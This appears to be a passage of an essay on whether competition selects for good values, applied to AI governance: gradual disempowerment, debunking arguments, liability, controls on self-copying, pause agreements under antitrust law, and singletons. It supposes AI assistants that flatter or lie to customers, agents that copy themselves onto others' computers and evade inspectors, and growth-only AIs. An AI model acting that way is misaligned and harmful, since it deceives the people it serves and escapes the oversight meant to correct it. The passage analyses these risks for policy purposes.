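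The history of slavery also fits the argument badly. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that slavery has existed almost everywhere and that its abolition was far from inevitable. He rejects the common view that people were bound to give it up as they became richer and better educated. Plantation slavery in the Americas, which Railton calls one of the most brutally exclusionary arrangements ever, began late in world history and lasted for centuries.

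Enslaved people had resisted for thousands of years, so their resistance can't by itself explain why slavery ended when it did. Spartacus, for example, led a revolt against Rome in 73 BC, but the Romans crushed it and kept slaves for centuries afterwards. Cohen's argument can still hold if injustice is a lasting weakness that brings an institution down only when something else changes. In that case, how long an injustice lasts depends mainly on when that other change happens.

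Blake doubts that unjust institutions are so fragile. People are good at persuading themselves that an unjust arrangement is just, and sometimes those who lose from it agree. Blake considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many poorer Americans vote against reducing it. Much of an institution can also survive under another name. After federal troops left the American South, Jim Crow segregation laws restored many of the features that had made slavery repugnant. Similarly, a developer could stop rewarding its models for users' approval and find that they still flatter people, because another part of training has the same effect.

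Some victims can't resist. Railton mentions people who are too scattered or frightened to organise, and people whose upbringing has taught them not to want what would be good for them. Children and future generations can't put pressure on anyone, so they depend on others who care about them. Outsiders may fight back, but a group that raids weak neighbours can grow richer for as long as those neighbours stay weak. The customers of a dishonest AI assistant may never find out that it is dishonest.

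Judging norms by their age would also favour the wrong side in some cases where most readers are confident of the answer. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, contrasts the belief that nobody should dominate or exploit others with the belief that some people are naturally inferior and belong at the bottom of society. Aristotle used the idea of natural inferiority to defend slavery, and something like that idea prevailed for most of recorded history. Smyth thinks emancipatory values became widespread no earlier than 1948.

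Smyth still hopes to justify emancipatory values by their history. Scientific theories also come out of a messy social process, but we trust many of them because that process is fairly good at exposing mistakes. Perhaps the process that spread emancipatory values was too. This suggests looking at how a norm spread as well as how long it has lasted. A norm that people chose after living under the alternatives has more in its favour than one an army imposed.

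### When rulers stop needing the ruled

Resistance and emigration put pressure on rulers mainly because rulers need people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove this need without a sudden takeover. They think economies and governments now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because both depend on human labour. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

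Governments have needed workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They can do without much of their citizens' tax money and use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful people loyal.

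Suppose a government spends 30 coins on schools, clinics and fair courts, and then collects 100 in taxes from its citizens' work, which leaves it with 70. If it neglects its citizens and spends 20 on police to control them, taxes fall to 60 and it is left with only 40, so even a selfish ruler does better by serving the public. Now suppose that AI companies pay 500 in taxes however the citizens live, that the citizens' work no longer brings in any taxes, and that automated police keep order for 5. Serving the public leaves 470 coins and neglecting it leaves 495, so a selfish ruler now does better by neglecting the public.

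Competition would then favour the government that neglects its people, because it has 25 more coins to spend on defence. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies, which may lose to less careful rivals if they insist on close human oversight. They also point out that until now, a destructive ideology could last only if enough of its followers survived. An ideology that spread among AI systems wouldn't have this limit.

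People might keep their influence in other ways, such as by owning the AI companies or voting for governments that share out the profits. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already one before it found oil, and its citizens still pay high taxes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can buy political and cultural influence, so when one protection fails, it may weaken the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and armies still needed people for much of their work, the old pressures would continue.

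The tracking argument is weaker either way, because it relies on people having bargaining power that they may lose. The abolition of slavery is poor evidence about what happens to mistreated people whose labour nobody wants.

### Why fitness may have no link to goodness

Huxley's lichens would have been the fittest plants in a frozen world without being the best. David Hume had made the broader point in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case never by themselves imply what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* similarly distinguishes explaining why people make moral judgements from showing that those judgements are justified. Millum's *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* argues that even knowing the biological function of morality isn't enough to identify what is good.

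The tracking argument is consistent with Hume's point if its standard of goodness comes from something other than survival. Someone who already thinks that suffering is bad can ask the factual question of whether norms that cause suffering die out sooner, and the answer could be yes.

Brian Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of anything. People escaped from plantations because of whippings and hunger, and adding that slavery was unjust seems to explain nothing more. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that moral facts exist, but it matters less here because whippings and hunger are a large part of what made slavery wrong. If they also made slavery less likely to last, survival is still some evidence of goodness.

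A creature that recognises what is just may not care about it. Railton discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it is safe. The knave can agree that cheating is unjust and ask "But what is that to me?" without having misunderstood anything. An AI could likewise predict exactly which actions people would call cruel and not care.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) raises a doubt about our standards of value. In nearly every culture, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Street asks realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, how natural selection is connected to these truths.

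If there is no connection between natural selection and moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have led us to the truth, so most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street considers this bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who look after their children have more descendants, whether or not parents ought to do so. Street concludes that moral truth must depend on our own attitudes, for example on what we would value after reflection.

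Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail. Others identify goodness with natural facts, such as facts about health and pain. On this view, an animal that evolved to avoid injury evolved to respond to something that matters. Street answers that some of these theories make value depend on our attitudes, and that the rest still face the dilemma.

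We might find that we approve of most of the norms that have survived. If selection also shaped our approval, this agreement would be little evidence that the norms are good, because selection could produce the same agreement whether they were good or bad.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this kind of argument with a hypothetical case in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If a conviction became common among AI systems because systems that held it sold better, the fact that they hold it would be no better evidence of its truth than a belief caused by the pill.

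Some debunking arguments apply to all values and others to only a few. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think evolution gives us reason to doubt egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Selfishness helps creatures survive, so selection can explain why people find it reasonable whether or not it is. Selection can't so easily explain why anyone cares about distant strangers. On this view, a value that exists in spite of selection deserves more trust than one that selection rewards, which is nearly the reverse of the tracking argument. But selection may have produced impartial concern as a by-product of kindness towards friends.

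Dale and Saad add that an AI might change its own values after coming across a debunking argument, even if the argument was unsound. An AI could therefore abandon values that had survived every competitor because of a bad argument.

Robin Hanson, who modelled the race to colonise space, thinks selection has mostly favoured people who break moral rules skilfully. Early humans developed norms in favour of sharing and against bullying and forming factions. Hanson argues that human intelligence then grew mainly because people competed to appear to follow these norms while conspiring with allies. Later, war drove much of cultural evolution among farmers, and capitalism has driven it since. Hanson thinks today's values are drifting in ways that make our civilisation less likely to last. He also thinks the parts of it we treasure will survive only if we combine them with something competitive, so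 he doesn't conclude that we should suppress competition.

Claims about why intelligence evolved are hard to test. Hypocrisy also can't be the full explanation, because it works only if most people follow the norms most of the time. A person who pretends to share gains nothing in a group where nobody expects sharing. Still, an AI market could reward skill at hypocrisy if developers can't tell honest agents from ones that only seem honest.

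### Kindness as a luxury

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, take a position between these extremes. They call inclusive morality, which gives weight to strangers and outsiders, a luxury good, likely to spread and last only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life, such as disease, scarcity and attacks from other groups. If those conditions return, or enough people believe they have, people may become less inclusive again.

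Sauer (2019) objects that this concedes too much to pessimists. If people include outsiders only when life is comfortable, they will exclude them in harsh conditions, when inclusion matters most.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, survival is evidence of different things in different environments. An inclusive norm that has lasted through fifty peaceful and prosperous years may not be robust. Harsh competition tends to remove inclusive norms, so a norm that survives it is more likely than average to be narrow. An AI doesn't have a human's evolved reaction to danger, so it could in principle stay generous under threat, but frightened people may choose a different AI. A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing an arms race has a strong reason to prefer an AI that cares only about the government's side.

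### Whose approval counts

We have to choose a standard to judge whether competition has produced good values. Dale and Saad list many candidates for what AI should follow, including people's present preferences, the preferences they would have with full information, the result of a fair procedure, and the good of all sentient beings. The main choice in judging the surviving value systems is whose approval to ask for.

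Our present approval is the easiest standard to measure. But some people are sadists, and Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI following human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Using today's standards also guarantees that the past will look worse than the present. Sauer answers that we judge old science by today's science too, and that our morality grew out of earlier moralities through experience. This defence is fair if people changed their minds because they learned something, but weaker if AI systems write most of what people read and keep them company, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. People might then come to approve of whatever values those systems have, and our approval in fifty years would no longer be an independent check on those values.

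The approval people would give if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully is harder to manipulate than the approval they give now. It would rule out many values that people hold because of mistakes, such as false beliefs about other races. But nobody can observe what people would think after perfect reflection, so anyone who claims to know could use that claim to override what people say now. People might also reflect carefully and still disagree.

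If we ask everyone affected, we include the outsiders whom a successful group harms. But we can't give each person a veto, because slaveholders would have vetoed abolition. Railton's standard avoids this problem by counting everyone's interests equally. We would still have to decide whether "everyone" includes animals, future generations and AI systems.

The survivors' approval of the outcome is almost no evidence that it is good. Suppose agents that want to build hospitals compete with agents that want to build paperclip factories. Whichever kind wins will say that things turned out well and point to what it built. Careful reflection won't change this, because each kind reflects by asking what best serves its aims. Survivors might disapprove if they were stuck with a custom they disliked, like the families who bound their daughters' feet to get them married. But agents that truly hold their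 values will approve of the outcome, whatever those values are.

Three kinds of AI could each do well in some form of competition. A cooperative but parochial AI is honest and generous towards its owner, its customers and its own copies, and ruthless towards everyone else. A patient, impartial AI gives equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of people not yet born, and saves most of its resources so that it can do more good later. A growth-only AI wants only to expand. The table gives rough guesses at who would approve of each.

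| Whose approval | Cooperative but parochial | Patient and impartial | Growth-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now | Its own side: yes. Others: no | Divided | No |
| People after reflection | Probably not, if it harms outsiders | Probably, if it also helps people now | Almost certainly not |
| Everyone affected, counted equally | No | Probably | No |
| The surviving AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

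The parochial AI is the one most likely to mislead us. Its customers would find it honest and helpful, and if we asked only them, we might conclude that competition had produced good values. The people it harmed would not be its customers, but perhaps employees of a rival company or people in a poorer country. We may still endorse some favouritism after reflection, since most people think parents may put their own children first, but few think parents may rob other people's children.

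The growth-only AI is easier to judge. It could win a race for unclaimed resources because nobody there can resist or leave, so the pressures that might remove a harmful norm would be missing, and its success would be evidence only of its speed. A person could approve of the result on reflection if its descendants led rich conscious lives, but that would be luck, because nothing in its aims would protect such lives.

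The patient, impartial AI has the best claim to approval, though people alive now might resent it. At 5% growth a year, a coin saved for a century becomes about 131 coins, so an AI that counted everyone equally might let someone go hungry today to feed many more people later, some of them not yet born. But the AI's survival wouldn't be evidence in favour of impartiality, because in the market models patient savers win whatever they are saving for. An equally patient miser would last just as long.

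## Changing what competition rewards

If values that people would endorse are losing, people can try to change the competition. What might work depends on why those values are losing.

| Why endorsed values lose | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conduct pays | An assistant that lies sells more | Liability, purchasing rules, reputation, pledges |
| Systems spread without anyone choosing them | An agent copies itself onto other people's computers | Control over copying |
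| Everyone races, though everyone would rather not | Developers cut short their safety tests | Binding agreements |
| A rival wants the race | A growth-only AI | An authority strong enough to stop it |

### Making good conduct pay

Suppose a sales assistant earns 10 extra coins whenever it lies to a customer. If courts catch one lie in 20, damages must exceed 200 coins per caught lie to make lying unprofitable. If the assistant gets better at hiding its lies and courts catch only one in 100, damages must exceed 1,000. Liability therefore works best for harms that are hard to hide, such as plane crashes. Where most lies stay hidden, liability also favours the liars who are hardest to catch.

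Large buyers can reward good conduct without going to court. Suppose an honest assistant earns 80 coins from private customers and a dishonest one earns 88. If public bodies spend 20 more coins only on assistants that pass an honesty audit, the honest one earns 100 and the dishonest one still earns 88. But the buyer decides what to reward, and the Pentagon has used its purchasing power to get fewer limits on AI.

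Responsible conduct can also help a company compete by improving its reputation. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's strategy, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. The effect will weaken if AI systems take over the research, since companies will then need fewer researchers.

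A pledge like the one against footbinding can also change payoffs. Businesses could promise to use honest agents and to favour each other as partners. As in the helping game, this could benefit even a small group if its members deal with each other often enough. But the pledge would mainly protect people who have something to offer the members. The members could be honest with each other and still agree to overcharge everyone else.

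### Controlling what can be copied

Fines and pledges do little to stop a program that spreads by itself, because it has no sales to lose and perhaps no owner to sue. Müller and colleagues want central control of AI replication. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, proposed something similar for robots that reproduce. A central facility would be the only place they could reproduce, and it could limit their numbers, test new designs and halt reproduction with a "kill switch". Software is harder to contain because it can be copied without a factory. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer a one-terabyte model in under 15 minutes.

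Regulators also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh suggest asking "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They would look for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its memories, tools or code carry over to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as retraining or the system's own rewriting.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as sales or test scores.
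- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and training changes. They could release an agent only if it couldn't rent computing power or deploy itself without supervision, and if they could revoke every variant. It would also have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

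These release rules are mostly yes-or-no, but the five properties come in degrees. A coding agent that starts helper agents, keeps notes, writes its own tools and uses a browser arguably has all five already, if its developer builds on whichever version sells best. Regulators would still have to decide how much of each property to allow.

Control over copying also has to be almost complete. Suppose inspectors delete 99% of unauthorised copies each week, and each copy they miss turns into 50. The number of copies then halves every week. But if a variant is slightly better at hiding and inspectors delete only 97% of its copies, its numbers grow by half every week. After ten weeks, 1,000 ordinary copies shrink to about one, while a single copy of the variant grows to about 58.

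Boudry thinks the danger is further away than Müller and colleagues do. Müller and colleagues reply by citing the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that scientists already knew before COVID-19 how animal viruses could reach people, and that stricter rules could have reduced the risk. The principle supports ancestry records more clearly than central control, because records cost little and do little harm if the danger turns out to be distant. Central control could itself do irreversible damage, because whoever controlled all copying would decide which values AI systems could have.

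### When rivals agree to slow down

A race between developers can be a social dilemma like the coin game. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both take their time over safety and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both will rush unless a binding agreement stops them.

Now suppose one of them enjoys the race and gets 2 extra points whenever it rushes. It then gets 4 points if both rush but only 3 under the agreement, so it won't sign. A growth-only agent would refuse for the same reason.

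Several AI developers say they would like to slow down together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

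On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that rivals could trust each other's promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei also asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals that day.

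Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but condemn some agreements outright, especially those to limit output. An agreement to pause AI development could be one of these. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety,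 because the Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better outcomes.

The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, since executives can praise the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything. An agreement that could hold would be easier to prove because it would need commitments, inspections and penalties, which Felstead points out would be evidence of an illegal agreement.

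An antitrust exemption would solve this problem, but companies could abuse it, because a pause that applied to everyone would keep today's leaders in front. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. (A moat, in business slang, is anything that keeps competitors out.) Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

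A sincere company and a self-serving one might ask for the same waiver, so the request is little evidence of motive. Checking what companies do with the extra time would be more useful, and outside evaluators could help with that.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that gains by rushing can still do so.

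A law could avoid the problems with both antitrust and voluntary promises, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy and a law binds even companies that would never have signed an agreement. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. But President Trump had rejected calls for regulation in September, and an American law wouldn't bind a developer in China.

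### Ending the competition

A single world authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could bind everyone. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It could enforce a pause, preserve values that would otherwise lose, and prevent anyone from building growth-only agents. At best, it would give people time to work out what they wanted before competition determined the outcome. Unlike a treaty, it could also stop an agent that wanted conflict, as long as it acted before the agent became too strong.

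Such an authority might last for a very long time. "AGI and Lock-in" (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally and correct any errors. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The chance that two or more become corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance of losing the majority is about 1 in 100,000. The institution could also keep copies of AI systems that understood the original goals, and consult them when it was unsure how to apply those goals.

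In his 2025 work on "persistent path dependence", William MacAskill argued that events this century could have extremely long-lasting effects even if no single ruler took over. For example, people who never aged could hold power indefinitely, or groups could settle star systems that nobody else could invade. Values could therefore become locked in before anyone deliberately chose to end the competition.

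Carlsmith finds the power to prevent competition frightening, because an authority that can suppress growth-only values can suppress any others too. He compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. The authority might become a tyranny, or it might just stagnate by shutting out anyone with a better method. It might also lock in the wrong values. For example, a world government that had locked in the values of 1700 might still allow slavery.

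People who want such an authority tend to imagine the version they would like best. Suppose a good authority would lead to a future worth 100 points, a bad one to a future worth nothing, and continued competition to a future worth 40. Creating an authority is then the better bet only if it has more than a 40% chance of being good. The authority might also fail to end competition, because its departments and AI systems could still compete with each other.

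Hanson has the opposite worry, that there is already too little selection among cultures. There used to be many small cultures, and famine, disease and war often destroyed those with harmful norms. Now there are only a few large ones, and peace and wealth protect them. Hanson argues that their norms still change quickly, but that selection no longer removes most of the bad changes, so cultures drift towards norms that make them less likely to last. One of his main examples is low birth rates. If women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations the population is about 13% of its original size. Hanson expects insular groups with large families to replace the rest eventually. A singleton could make drift worse, because it would have no successful neighbours to copy.

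A norm that makes a culture less likely to last isn't necessarily bad. People may have small families for reasons they would still endorse on reflection, and some of the changes Hanson calls drift may be lessons people have learned. But values do little good once nobody holds them, so even someone who doesn't care about growth has a reason to want their values to stay competitive.

Despite the dangers, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least to stop agents that value only growth. One option is to ban only those agents and let all others compete. That would require much less control over what people value, but it would be hard to enforce. An AI that plans to build hospitals later may expand just as fast now as a growth-only AI, so inspectors couldn't tell them apart by their behavior. They would need either a reliable way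 to read an AI's values or a limit on everyone's expansion. The hospital builder might welcome such a limit, since it would no longer have to use up resources to keep up.
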